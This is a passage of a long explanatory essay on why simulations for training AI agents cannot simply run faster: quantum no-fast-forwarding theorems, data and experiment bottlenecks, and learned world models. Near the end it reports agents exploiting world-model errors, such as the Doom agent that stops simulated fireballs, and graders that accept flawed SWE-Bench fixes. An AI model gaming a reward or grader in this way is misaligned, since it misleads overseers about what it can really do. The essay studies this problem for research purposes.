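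Berry, Ahokas and colleagues prove the theorem in *Efficient quantum algorithms for simulating sparse Hamiltonians*. A Hamiltonian is a table of numbers that specifies which states of a quantum system are connected and how strongly, which determines how the system evolves. In the theorem's setting, the simulator can learn about the Hamiltonian only through queries, each of which returns the entries in one column. They design a system whose evolution answers a question known to need many queries.

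Computing the parity of N bits means finding whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so an ordinary computer has to read all N. A quantum computer can query several bits in superposition, but it still needs N/2 queries.

The system is a particle on a row of positions numbered from 0 to N. The link between position j and the next has strength √((N − j)(j + 1))/2. With these strengths, a particle that starts at position 0 spreads out along the row and comes together again at position N after a time π.

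Berry and colleagues then add a second row below the first. The links run straight ahead along each row where a bit is 0 and cross between the rows where it is 1. With the bits 1, 0, 1, a particle that starts in the upper row crosses down, stays down, and crosses back up. It ends in the row where it started, so the number of 1s is even. Simulating the system for a time π and checking which row the particle is in therefore gives the parity.

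Each query to the Hamiltonian takes at most two queries to the bits. If a simulation needed fewer than N/4 queries to the Hamiltonian, it would therefore reveal the parity with fewer than N/2 queries to the bits, which is impossible. Berry and colleagues express the result in scaled time, which is ordinary time multiplied by the Hamiltonian's overall strength (here N/2). Otherwise anyone could make a system evolve faster by strengthening all its links. So:

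scaled time τ = (N/2) × π

queries needed ≥ N/4 = τ/2π

Simulating twice as much time takes at least twice as many queries. The work required by Berry and colleagues' simulation method grows only slightly faster than the simulated time, so this lower bound is close to the best possible. But the bound applies to a simulator that must handle any Hamiltonian and has no information about it beyond the answers to its queries. Berry and colleagues point out that the structure of a particular system may permit a shortcut.

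Atia and Aharonov (2016), in *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and Exponentially Precise Measurements*, give the simulator a compact description of the system and ask whether much bigger shortcuts are possible, in which a quantum computer with n qubits (quantum bits) simulates a time that grows exponentially with n, using a number of operations that grows only polynomially. A method that did this for all systems of the kind Berry and colleagues used would imply that BQP equals PSPACE, which hardly anyone expects. BQP contains the problems that a quantum computer can solve quickly, and PSPACE contains those that can be solved with little memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

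In the proof, a computer must find the far end of a path of up to 2ⁿ points, which is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Atia and Aharonov first prove that fast-forwarding a system is equivalent to measuring its energy very precisely with little computation. Such a measurement leaves a particle on the path in a wave that is symmetric about the middle. When the computer then checks the particle's position, it has at least a one-in-ten chance of finding the particle in the farther half. The computer cuts off the path behind the particle and starts again. Each success removes at least half of the remaining path, so about n successes are enough to reach the end.

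### More processors, and typical systems

The parity proof counts the total number of queries, so it does not rule out faster simulation on many processors. Chia, Chung and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation* that a machine could make all its queries at once. The total work would still grow with the simulated time, but the waiting time might not.

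Chia and colleagues close this gap by measuring depth, the number of operations that have to happen one after another. They build systems whose evolution computes a chain, g(g(g(…x))), in which each application of the function g needs the result of the one before. A simulator whose depth grew more slowly than the simulated time would finish the chain in fewer sequential steps than it requires. If g is a random shuffling of numbers that the computer can only query, this limit holds without further assumptions. If the computer has a full description of the system, the limit depends on the assumption that nobody can shortcut a hash chain, in which a program scrambles a number, then scrambles the output, and so on. Cryptographers widely assume this but have not proved it.

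The same paper covers simulators that are not digital computers, such as a set of atoms arranged to imitate another material. These can't do much better than digital computers if the atoms interact only with near neighbours. The result is a theoretical version of a familiar problem in training, where running a thousand extra copies of a simulation doesn't shorten one long run.

All these proofs use systems designed to be difficult, so they leave open whether natural systems are easier to fast-forward. *Sustained growth of quantum circuit complexity in many-body Hamiltonian dynamics* (Lee, Pilatowsky-Cameo and Choi, September 2026) proves that nearly all systems in a very broad class are hard to fast-forward too. The class contains lattices of qubits in which only nearby qubits interact and some interaction acts in every region. If someone picks the interaction strengths at random, the probability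 of getting a system that a polynomial-size circuit can fast-forward is zero. The proof needs no unproven assumptions, and the result holds even if the circuit's designer can do unlimited ordinary computation beforehand.

Lee and colleagues reach this result by counting. Circuits with few operations can produce only a limited number of clearly different states. A typical system passes through so many states, and spends so little time near each, that at almost any late moment it is in a state that no small circuit can produce. "Late" here means after a time that grows exponentially with the number of particles, which for an everyday object is far longer than the age of the universe, so the theorem has very little bearing on simulating the next ten seconds of a robot's activity. Unlike the parity argument, the theorem also doesn't show that the work grows in proportion to time.

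### Systems that allow a shortcut

A computer can work out where a clock's hour hand will be in a million hours without simulating each hour. Dividing a million by 12 leaves a remainder of 4, so the hand will be four hours further on. Atia and Aharonov show that the same method works for quantum systems whose parts do not affect one another's motion. Each part has a phase that turns at a fixed rate, so a computer can multiply the rate by the time and discard the whole turns. The method works for systems of electrons that don't interact once the computer has found a description that separates them into independent parts.

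*Fast-forwarding quantum evolution* (Gu, Somma and Şahinoğlu, 2021) adds to the list of exceptions systems of spins in which swapping any two makes no difference, and some systems that allow a smaller saving as long as their energy stays low. These exceptions are consistent with the theorems, which limit how fast the hardest systems in a class can be simulated. By Lee and colleagues' measure, the exceptions are vanishingly rare, and a small random disturbance is enough to remove the saving. They are probably more common among the models physicists study, because physicists prefer models they can solve.

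Real objects also exchange energy and information with their surroundings. The speed limit generally still applies to such dissipative systems. *Efficient simulation of sparse Markovian quantum dynamics* (2016) proves a no-fast-forwarding theorem for them, again using parity. But researchers have recently found large groups of exceptions. *Lévy-Khintchine Structure Enables Fast-Forwardable Lindbladian Simulation* (2025) identifies dissipative processes that are equivalent to an average over many ordinary evolutions of different lengths. In the simplest case, those lengths behave like the distance covered by a random walk, which grows only with the square root of the number of steps. *Fast-forwardable Lindbladians imply quantum phase estimation* (2025) describes a saving of this size, so simulating a hundred times as much time takes roughly ten times the work.

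*Exponential Lindbladian fast forwarding and exponential amplification of certain Gibbs state properties* (2025) shows an exponential speedup, but only for systems that change purely through dissipation with a particular structure. Physics World's *How can you fast-forward a quantum simulation?* explains that, for these systems, the number of consecutive steps grows very slowly with the simulated time. It is not yet known how far such shortcuts extend to other dissipative systems.

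The theorems concern whole classes of systems, which is easy to forget when applying them to a particular one. *An Oracle-Free Quantum Algorithm for Nonadiabatic Quantum Molecular Dynamics* (2026) deals with molecules in which the motions of electrons and nuclei strongly affect each other. It argues that, because such systems can in general carry out any quantum computation, the depth of a simulation must grow at least in proportion to the simulated time. This is a good reason not to expect a shortcut that works for all such molecules, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut for a particular one.

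### Steps and seconds

The theorems bound the number of operations, but not the time each operation takes. Suppose a system's scaled time advances by a million units every second. Berry and colleagues' bound then requires at least 1,000,000 ÷ 2π ≈ 159,000 queries for each simulated second. The theorem would allow a computer that made ten million queries a second to run that system at about 63 times real time. The need for operations in proportion to simulated time therefore prevents a simulation from running faster than real time only when the real system changes about as fast as the computer can operate.

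Electrons in a molecule change much faster than that, so McClean and colleagues are right to expect a fully detailed simulation of chemistry to lag far behind. Their example is rust, which can take months to form. Someone who simulated a single set of molecules in full detail might have to wait about as long to see them react.

Transition state theory, a standard method in chemistry, calculates the speed of a reaction from the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross, without following the molecules over time. Simulators for training agents simplify in a similar way. The simulated humanoid robot in *BiGym 2.0* can run faster than real time because the program tracks the robot's body parts and leaves out its atoms. The theorems don't cover the practical limits on such a program, which are the length of its time step and the latency of the chip.

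### Asking for less detail

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether coarse-graining, which replaces a system's full description with a simpler one, can overcome irreducibility. They grouped the cells of each of the 256 simple cellular automata into blocks and replaced each block with a single cell that kept only part of the information. A coarse-graining succeeds if running the original automaton and then simplifying the result always gives the same answer as simplifying the starting row and then running a new, coarser automaton.

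Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If each block of three cells becomes a 1 when all three are 1, and a 0 otherwise, the blocks follow rule 128, which is easy to predict. This simplification discards the small details of rule 146 but predicts exactly what happens to its larger structures.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110, which they describe as the only one of these rules with proven irreducibility. This is good evidence that a system can be irreducible in detail and still predictable in outline, but the outline is not always useful. The predictable version of rule 110 shows only that one pattern of five cells never appears after the start. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, and Israeli and Goldenfeld could not tell whether a search with more computing power would have succeeded.

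Wolfram accepts much of this. He writes in *Can AI Solve Science?* that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that are predictable with limited effort, and that science mostly works inside them. The remaining disagreement is about how often the aspects people care about lie in such a pocket.

For many physical systems they probably do. Besides their discouraging theorem about whole systems, Lee and colleagues prove that small parts of a system stay simple once they have reached thermal equilibrium. The state of the whole system keeps getting more complex for an exponentially long time, but measurements of one small region show only what its temperature would predict.

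Similarly, an engineer designing a jet engine needs the average flow, the temperatures and the range over which they fluctuate, but not the exact path of each eddy, since the eddies differ between any two runs of the real engine. If a fault appears in one run out of a thousand, a few thousand simulations with random variations will very likely reveal it, and they can all run at the same time. An agent learning to control the engine needs the same information, because its policy has to work whichever eddies occur. The simulator may even be a neural network that has learned to take long time steps.

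Coarse-graining doesn't make every question answerable, however. Whether a system will ever reach thermal equilibrium is a very coarse question, but McClean and colleagues discuss a proof that no algorithm can answer it for every one-dimensional chain of particles. The proof relies on specially constructed, infinitely long chains. A computer could in principle go through all the possible states of a finite system, but even for a system of modest size this would take longer than the age of the universe.

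The difficulty is more practical when the simulated world contains computers. An agent learning to write software has to see exactly what its programs do, and a rough average of their output is usually useless. If one of those programs computes a long hash chain, each link has to be computed in order, so extra processors won't help, and the simulated computer can't run the program faster than the fastest real computer could.

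## The view that real experiments and real data set the pace

However fast a simulator runs, an agent can learn from it only what its makers put into it. Some researchers and company founders therefore care little about the theorems on how fast a machine can simulate. They think the slow part is finding out how the real world behaves, which takes measurements, experiments and sometimes years of waiting.

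### Simulators need measurements

Chess is unusually easy to simulate because its rules fit on a page and a program that follows them makes no errors, so an agent can play itself millions of times. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that people who expect superhuman AI have drawn the wrong conclusions from the success of chess programs. Nobody has such rules for most of the world. Lee's main point, as quoted by a reader of Understanding AI, is that "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation".

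Running more copies of a simulation doesn't correct its errors. If the joint friction of the simulated Genesis arms is wrong, all 131,072 arms train with the same wrong friction, and only a measurement on a real arm will reveal the error.

The number of measurements a simulator needs depends on the task. Dactyl's developers trained it on many randomly altered hands, so they needed only a rough range for each property. Gigaflow needed no human driving data, because its developers already knew the rules of the road and roughly how a car moves. Lee's argument is much stronger for tasks whose rules nobody knows even roughly.

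Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that most work is like this. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text. The internet has plenty of text about negotiating or managing people, but hardly any step-by-step records of someone doing these things. Reed compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed also argues that improving sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example, gains nothing if there are no examples, although developers often hope it will make up for the shortage.

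Developers can build practice tasks by hand, but that is slow too. Reed says that at one company, Mechanize, one engineer spends a week on an environment that corrects a single observed failure. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for several leading AI developers, as saying that too few experts can design environments and that hurrying produces "slop". Automatic graders can also be wrong. According to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that these graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software. An agent that practises against such a grader can learn partly the wrong thing, however fast the simulation runs.

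### Outcomes that take years

Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to run a company, and the reward is the company's value after ten years. Each attempt takes ten years and requires funding a real company. It produces a single reward for thousands of decisions, and luck affects that reward. In an Atari game, the algorithm separates luck from skill by playing thousands more times. A developer with enough money could found a thousand companies at once, but would still wait ten years for the first results.

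The alternative is to simulate the company, which means writing down how customers, employees and rivals will react. Reed suspects that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't do this, because people form many of their preferences only when they encounter a product and decide whether to buy it. Reed takes this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

This view is too strong as a general claim. Businesses forecast demand from past behaviour with some success, and a crude simulated market could probably teach an agent not to run out of cash. But errors build up over long simulated periods, because a wrong guess about the first year's sales changes the conditions for every later year. Reed spends weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours, and finds the plans nearly worthless after five minutes of play against real opponents.

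Safety precautions can slow feedback even when each attempt is short. Transformer, a news site about AI, cites a case study of self-driving cars by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in four hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars have used a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it has taken decades because they have to be careful about what they try on public roads.

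### Companies that build laboratories

Mathematics has moved faster than other sciences partly because a computer can check a proof almost at once. *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese article by 机器之心 about an interview with Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's creators, notes that OpenAI had just released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, some with computer-checkable proofs. Researchers have no comparable way to check whether a new alloy will crack when it gets hot. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draws the same contrast with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and resolves only part of the question.

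Fedus left OpenAI in 2025 and co-founded Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million to build AI scientists and laboratories for them to use. The company's investor a16z writes in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that "nature becomes the reinforcement learning environment". Fedus considers the published data on materials a poor basis for training because two groups may do the same experiment and reach different conclusions, and papers leave out details of how a material was made and almost never report failures. Periodic uses physics simulations to work out which arrangements of atoms might be stable. But Fedus argues that even a superintelligent system that had read everything and run such simulations would still have several plausible hypotheses, and would need an experiment to choose between them.

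Computers can already propose materials faster than laboratories can make them. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests language models on finding new insulating materials that would carry heat out of computer chips. All seven models tested found candidates that are stable according to calculations, and the best found four per run on average. Only one candidate had a plausible recipe. Trying a recipe also takes furnace time. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a typical step at A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California, as three hours at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Robots can load furnaces all night, and the laboratory can buy more furnaces, but each batch still takes three hours.

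Periodic's experience partly contradicts the view that experiments set the pace. 机器之心 reports that soon after the company's first small laboratory started up, its scientists said they couldn't make sense of all the data and needed help. For a while, at least, the research was limited by analysis, which AI can speed up.

### How much faster science could go

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has estimated how far experiments would hold back a very capable AI. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024, imagines millions of AI researchers, each smarter than a Nobel laureate and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei guesses that they would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical that they could fit 100 years into one. Experiments take a certain time, and some have to follow others because each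 depends on what the last one showed. So:

shortest possible time = number of experiments in sequence × time per experiment

A project with ten mouse experiments in a row, each lasting three months and followed by three months of analysis, would take five years. If an AI did the analysis a hundred times faster, each analysis would take about a day and the project would take about two and a half years. Infinitely fast analysis would save only about nine more days. To finish in six months, the AI would have to learn enough from two experiments to make the other eight unnecessary.

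Amodei still expects a tenfold speed-up, largely because many discoveries don't depend on one another. Ten times as many projects produce ten times as many discoveries, even if no single project finishes sooner. Some past delays also had little to do with experiments. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

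One commenter in the discussion thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone can be confident that most of these delays can't be shortened or avoided. Amodei partly agrees and expects AI to replace some slow experiments with faster ones, such as testing on cells instead of animals. The estimate is a guess, as Amodei says, but the reasoning about sequence is sound for any experiment that has no faster substitute.

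### Forethought's reply

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, answers the argument from data. It considers a future in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software, with each improvement speeding up the next. Reed thinks such systems, confined to a data centre, would get better at tests but not at most real work. Forethought thinks they would find a far better way of learning and could then learn real jobs quickly.

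The reply depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can learn either game. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna, but people now use it to learn string theory. So an efficient learning algorithm developed on virtual tasks should also work on real ones, even though the networks trained along the way would not.

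Reed objected that nobody can judge a learning algorithm without real problems to try it on. Forethought proposes developing algorithms on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and testing them on very different ones, such as the online game World of Warcraft or specialised accounting software, along with a few real jobs. An algorithm that still works on such different tasks would probably work on real jobs too.

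If this is right, variety matters more than accuracy in the simulated worlds used to develop such an algorithm. A made-up economy with the wrong prices can still show whether an algorithm quickly learns how prices behave. Accuracy would matter later, when the agent learns a particular job, but it could then learn directly from reality.

For that stage, Forethought suggests having a thousand people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras. In four months, they would record about 300 years of experience per job. The recordings would also supply the examples that Reed says are missing, at least for jobs that people already do.

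Forethought concedes that a shortage of data may significantly delay the point at which AI can do AI research by itself. It expects data problems to slow progress after that point too, for two reasons. AI systems will invent techniques that no human has written about, and will understand these less well than older ones. Once they are better than human experts, they will also have to make their own high-quality examples, which is harder than collecting them from people. In Forethought's illustration, a stage that would have taken four months takes six, and the next takes six weeks instead of a month. Progress still accelerates, and Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the total time.

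Forethought is less sure that companies will hand over their data, since their knowledge often keeps them ahead of competitors. It gives the example of three firms that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and earn $1 a year each. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, the industry would earn $5, but the third firm would take $4 of it because its ingredient would be scarce. Each firm therefore has a reason to hold out, because an equal share of the $9 is only $3. Forethought doesn't know how realistic this is, but still guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid progress in AI research.

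### What the reply assumes

Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person takes in over a lifetime, according to Forethought. Closing that gap would require an algorithm nobody has found yet. Forethought is unsure whether ordinary training will ever match human efficiency. It is more hopeful about models that learn from what they have just seen as they work. It says this would probably require them to think in an internal code instead of words, and perhaps a design change as large as the introduction of the transformer.

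Its examples are better evidence that algorithms transfer between tasks than that they can learn from little data. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, but it needed an enormous number of games in a perfect simulator for each. The human examples show that fast learning is possible. According to Transformer, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. But the teenager has already spent years moving around and watching traffic, so those 20 hours are only part of the data involved.

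Another difficulty is that the digital tasks on which Forethought would test its algorithms mostly give results within minutes or hours. An algorithm that does well on them may still be bad at learning from results that take years to arrive. Fast simulation could help, because a simulated company can run through ten years in an afternoon. The simulation needn't be realistic to test whether an algorithm can trace a bankruptcy back to a decision made eight simulated years earlier.

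The 300 years of recordings have the same weakness as parallel copies, because no single recording lasts longer than four months. The people recorded would be at different stages of their work, so the recordings would cover both new and old companies, much like the staggered starts that Bharthulwar and colleagues used for robots. But no recording would show both a founder's decision and its result ten years later. Company archives could link some past decisions to their results. The four-month limit hardly matters for most jobs, because a bookkeeper or a programmer usually finds out within weeks whether the work was good. Forethought's guess is therefore much more plausible for such jobs than for running a company.

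### What a perfect learner would still wait for

An agent that drew every possible conclusion from each observation would need fewer experiments than a human scientist, but it would still have to wait for any results it couldn't work out from existing data. Amodei's example is particle physics, where researchers have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. A cleverer physicist might get a bigger accelerator built sooner, but would still need its results.

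Random variation among patients also lengthens trials. The average new cancer drug extends life by only a few months, as Amodei points out, and patients' survival times differ by much more than that. However good the analysis, a trial must include many patients to detect such a small effect, and detecting one half as large takes roughly four times as many. Hospitals can treat them all at the same time, but the trial must still run long enough for the drug to make a difference. Large effects show up sooner. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID, for example, in nine months, though Amodei thinks two would have been enough.

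The longest delays are in research on ageing. Transformer reports that both sides of the argument mostly accept this kind of delay, and that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Amodei says scientists might double the human lifespan within ten years and not yet know it. He hopes for a reliable biological marker of ageing, such as a blood test, that would show within months whether a drug works. Researchers could check a marker against stored samples from people whose later lives are on record. But those people never took the new drug, and a drug can improve a marker without lengthening anyone's life.

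## The view that learned simulators can skip the slow calculation

Developers of learned simulators also need measurements of the real world, but they use them to train a neural network instead of writing equations. The simulation runs faster if the network's predictions take less computing than the physics would. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) recommends using such networks in place of environments where practice is expensive, including robotics and scientific research.

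How much speed a learned simulator adds depends on what it predicts. Networks that replace a slow physics calculation can be hundreds of times faster than the original, but those that generate video mostly run at about real time. Developers value the video networks because nobody has to build the simulated world by hand.

### Training the network, then training the agent inside it

The network learns from transitions. Each transition consists of a state of the world, the action the agent took, and the state that followed. A robot's cameras can record transitions, or a physics program can compute them. The network f predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and training adjusts it to reduce the average of

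error = |f(stateₜ, actionₜ) − stateₜ₊₁|²

To simulate a longer period, a program feeds each prediction back into the network along with the agent's next action. The agent receives the predictions as its observations and learns by reinforcement learning, as it would in any other environment.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber made the idea popular in *World Models* (2018). They used a scene from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. A program recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A policy with only about a thousand adjustable weights then practised entirely inside these predictions. In the real game it survived for an average of 1,092 steps, above the 750 that count as solving the task.

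Working with compressed images saves the cost of drawing pictures while the agent practises. Danijar Hafner and colleagues used this in Dreamer, a series of agents that learn in the same way. DreamerV2 (2021) played each Atari game for about 38 days of game time, as much as DeepMind's 2015 agent had. From the recorded moments, its program started 2,500 imagined runs at a time, each 15 steps long, and these added up to 468 billion imagined steps per game. A step covers a fifteenth of a second, so:

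468,000,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 31 billion simulated seconds, or about 990 years

DreamerV2 trained in just under ten days on one GPU and reached human-level scores on the benchmark as a whole. Its imagined runs added up to 990 years, so the aggregate speed was about 36,000 times real time, and each run went roughly 14 times faster than real time. But each run lasted one second, so the agent relied on another network to estimate the reward that would come later.

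The method also works for some real robots. Embodied AI 101, a podcast, describes the Robotic World Model from ETH Zürich, a network that carries information from one step to the next. Policies trained on its predictions ran on real robots without further training.

### Generated video runs at about real time

Dreamer 4 (2025) generates images detailed enough for a person to play in, but is much slower. It produces 21 frames a second on one data-centre GPU, while Minecraft, the game it imitates, runs at 20. Its agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never practised in the game itself. The agent still found diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 actions in a row, though only in 0.7% of attempts.

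Models that generate many different worlds run at similar speeds. Google DeepMind's Genie series turns a written description into a world a user can move through. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, report 24 frames a second, and Harvey (2026), in *World Models Just Got Their GPT-2 Moment*, gives 22 for the competing Odyssey-2 Pro. Rivas and Kumar (2026), in *Genie 4 is now available*, say the newest version, Genie 4, became available to some of Google's subscribers in November 2026, with real-time sound and editing. These models play their frames at the normal rate, so one simulated second takes about one second.

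Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain part of the computing load. To generate each frame, the network has to take into account everything it has generated so far, a record that keeps growing. If a user returns to a place after a minute, the network must refer back to what was there a minute ago, and it must do this several times a second.

A learned copy of a world that already exists as a program can be far slower than the original. GameNGen, a network that Google researchers trained in 2024 to imitate Doom, ran at about 20 frames a second on one TPU. ViZDoom, a research version of the actual game, runs at up to 7,000 frames a second on a single processor core.

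This matters for training, where an agent may need a billion steps. Robohub's *Interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* describes a learned simulator for robot arms that produces 15 frames a second on one consumer GPU. At that rate, a billion steps would take more than two years, or about 18 hours on a thousand GPUs. GPUDrive, the driving simulator with simple geometric cars, would take 30 to 90 minutes to run the same number of steps on one GPU.

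Paxton (2026) says in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* that powerful world models often require too much computation to train a policy in. Joseph Amigo and Rooholla Khorrambahkt propose using two networks. A large one predicts what happens during a run. A small one imitates the large one's behaviour near that run, and the learning algorithm uses the small one to work out how a slightly different action would have changed the result. That calculation works backwards through every step of the run, so it takes much less computation in a small network.

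Another way to reduce computation is to predict something simpler than video. *PointWorld* predicts in 3D and takes 0.1 seconds per prediction, which is fast enough for planning. A program tries several action sequences in the network, carries out the start of the best one on a real robot arm, and then plans again.

The main attraction of video models is variety. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* describes a network that learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video of people, without any robot. It takes a robot's motor commands and generates the resulting images, an approach Nvidia's Jim Fan calls "Simulation 2.0", and nobody had to write down the physics or model the objects.

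It is less clear how much agents can learn in the most varied worlds. Parker-Holder and Fruchter let an existing agent, SIMA, pursue goals in Genie 3. This shows that an agent can act there, but not that practice improves it. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* still lists worlds where agents learn new skills as a future application. In its robotics experiment, another model plans a task and sends the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation runs.

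### Networks that replace a physics solver

Much larger gains in speed are possible when the existing calculation is slow. The title of Ars Technica's *From 15 hours to one minute* (2026), about machine learning in General Motors' development work, describes a 900-fold speedup. An engineer would also need to know the error, because a fast answer is useless if it is wrong.

Physics solvers are slow partly because they take short time steps. A solver for air flow divides the air into small cells and repeatedly works out how each affects its neighbours. If the air crosses several cells in one step, many solvers give nonsense. A network trained on many finished calculations can directly predict the state hundreds or thousands of these short steps later.

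Weather forecasting provides the best evidence on both speed and accuracy. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) describes the atmosphere by temperature, wind and other quantities at about a million points on a global grid. It predicts the weather six hours ahead from the present weather and the weather six hours earlier. HRES, the leading European forecasting model of the time, advanced in steps of seven and a half minutes, so one GraphCast step replaced 48 HRES steps.

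A ten-day forecast takes 40 GraphCast steps and less than a minute on one TPU:

864,000 simulated seconds ÷ 60 = 14,400 times real time

This is the speed of a single copy. HRES can take hours on a supercomputer to produce the same forecast. GraphCast was also more accurate than HRES on 90% of 1,380 test measures, which covered different quantities, altitudes and forecast lengths.

Its forecasts become blurred after several days. When a storm could go either of two ways, a network can minimise its average error by predicting a weak storm in both places. Google DeepMind's GenCast (2024) instead generates one possible future at a time, and a user can run it repeatedly to see the range. It produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes, or 2,700 times real time, and on 97% of measures it beat the leading conventional system that also produces a range of forecasts.

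These speeds are consistent with the theorems on fast-forwarding, because the networks predict only a coarse-grained atmosphere. They show that a coarse-grained description can be predicted in long steps even when nobody has found a simple formula for it.

At least part of the slow calculation had also already been done. GraphCast learned from 39 years of past weather, which a conventional weather model had reconstructed from observations, and it needs a similar reconstruction of today's weather to start from. An engineering company usually has to generate its own training examples. Suppose a network needs 1,000 solver runs of 15 hours each, and then answers in a minute. The company uses 15,000 hours of computing before the network gives its first answer, and the network takes about 1,000 uses to save that much time, not counting the time spent training it. An agent that needs millions of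 trials would pass that point quickly, but an engineer checking twenty designs would finish sooner by running the solver.

Published speed-ups may also be overstated. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim (2024) found that 60 of 76 papers claiming to beat a standard solver on fluid-related problems had compared their network with a weak solver. A good solver may run much faster than the one in the comparison if it only has to be as accurate as the network.

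Forecasting is easier than training an agent in one respect, because the weather doesn't respond to the forecast. A network that simulates a jet engine for an agent must predict what happens after any control setting the agent might try, including unreasonable ones that engineers would have left out of the training data.

### Errors that build up

Since each prediction is the starting point for the next, a small early error affects everything after it. Suppose every prediction adds an error of 0.1% and each step also enlarges the existing error by 10%. After ten steps the total error is about 1.6%, which may not matter. After fifty it is about 116%, so the prediction is worthless. The network also becomes less accurate as it goes on, because it learned from real states and now receives slightly impossible ones.

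O’Shei (2026), in *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps*, summarises a test of this called WorldOracle. Its developers, from Princeton, NVIDIA and several other institutions, gave seven leading world models the starting scene and the actions from real robot recordings, then compared the generated video with what had happened. Scores for three of the models fell as the videos got longer:

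| Model | First 30 seconds | Whole recording |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 |

The models simulated the robot much more accurately than the objects it touched. On one set of recordings, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm but 45.4 for the object in its grip. This is a problem for training because the point of most robot tasks is to move an object.

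Long runs are hard for the Genie models too. Google DeepMind says details in Genie 4 can drift over time, and it limits continuous interaction to about a minute, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3.

One remedy is to train the network on its own predictions. GraphCast first learned to predict one step. Its training then gradually lengthened the task to 12 steps in a row, or three days, and penalised errors along the whole sequence. This made the later days of its forecasts more accurate but the first few less accurate. GameNGen's training instead added random noise to the earlier frames, so the network learned to correct flawed images rather than copy the flaws. Without the noise, image quality deteriorated badly within a few dozen frames.

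Longer steps also help, because errors build up over fewer predictions. GraphCast forecasts ten days of weather in 40 predictions, while a video model at 24 frames a second needs 1,440 predictions for one minute of video.

A person can steer a robot through the Robohub simulator, a video model, for more than ten minutes (about 9,000 frames), and the video stays physically plausible. But its training covered only four tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block, so it has to simulate far less than Genie does.

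### Agents that exploit the network's mistakes

A network that predicts accurately in most situations can still ruin training, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behavior earns the most reward. If the network makes a mistake that benefits the agent, the agent will probably learn to exploit it.

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent learned to exploit errors in a network's predictions of the game Doom. It moved in a way that made the predicted monsters stop throwing fireballs, so it survived almost indefinitely in the predictions but died quickly in the real game. To counter this, they made the predictions more random. The network gives several possible next states with a probability for each, and raising a setting called temperature makes the less likely ones come up more often. A trick that depends on one particular mistake then stops working reliably.

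| Temperature | Steps survived in the predictions | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agent trained at the lowest temperature did slightly worse in the real game than a random agent, which survived for 210 steps. At the highest temperature, the predicted game was so chaotic that the agent learned less from it. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test their policies in the real game to find the best temperature, which is easy with Doom but expensive with a robot.

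The WorldOracle results suggest how the same thing could happen with robots. In one recording, a real gripper reached for a piece of fruit and missed, but the model's video showed it lifting the fruit. O'Shei attributes such errors to training data that consists mostly of successful demonstrations. An agent rewarded for lifting fruit in such a model could learn to close its gripper near the fruit without grasping it. Adding more failed attempts to the training data should help, but someone would have to record them.

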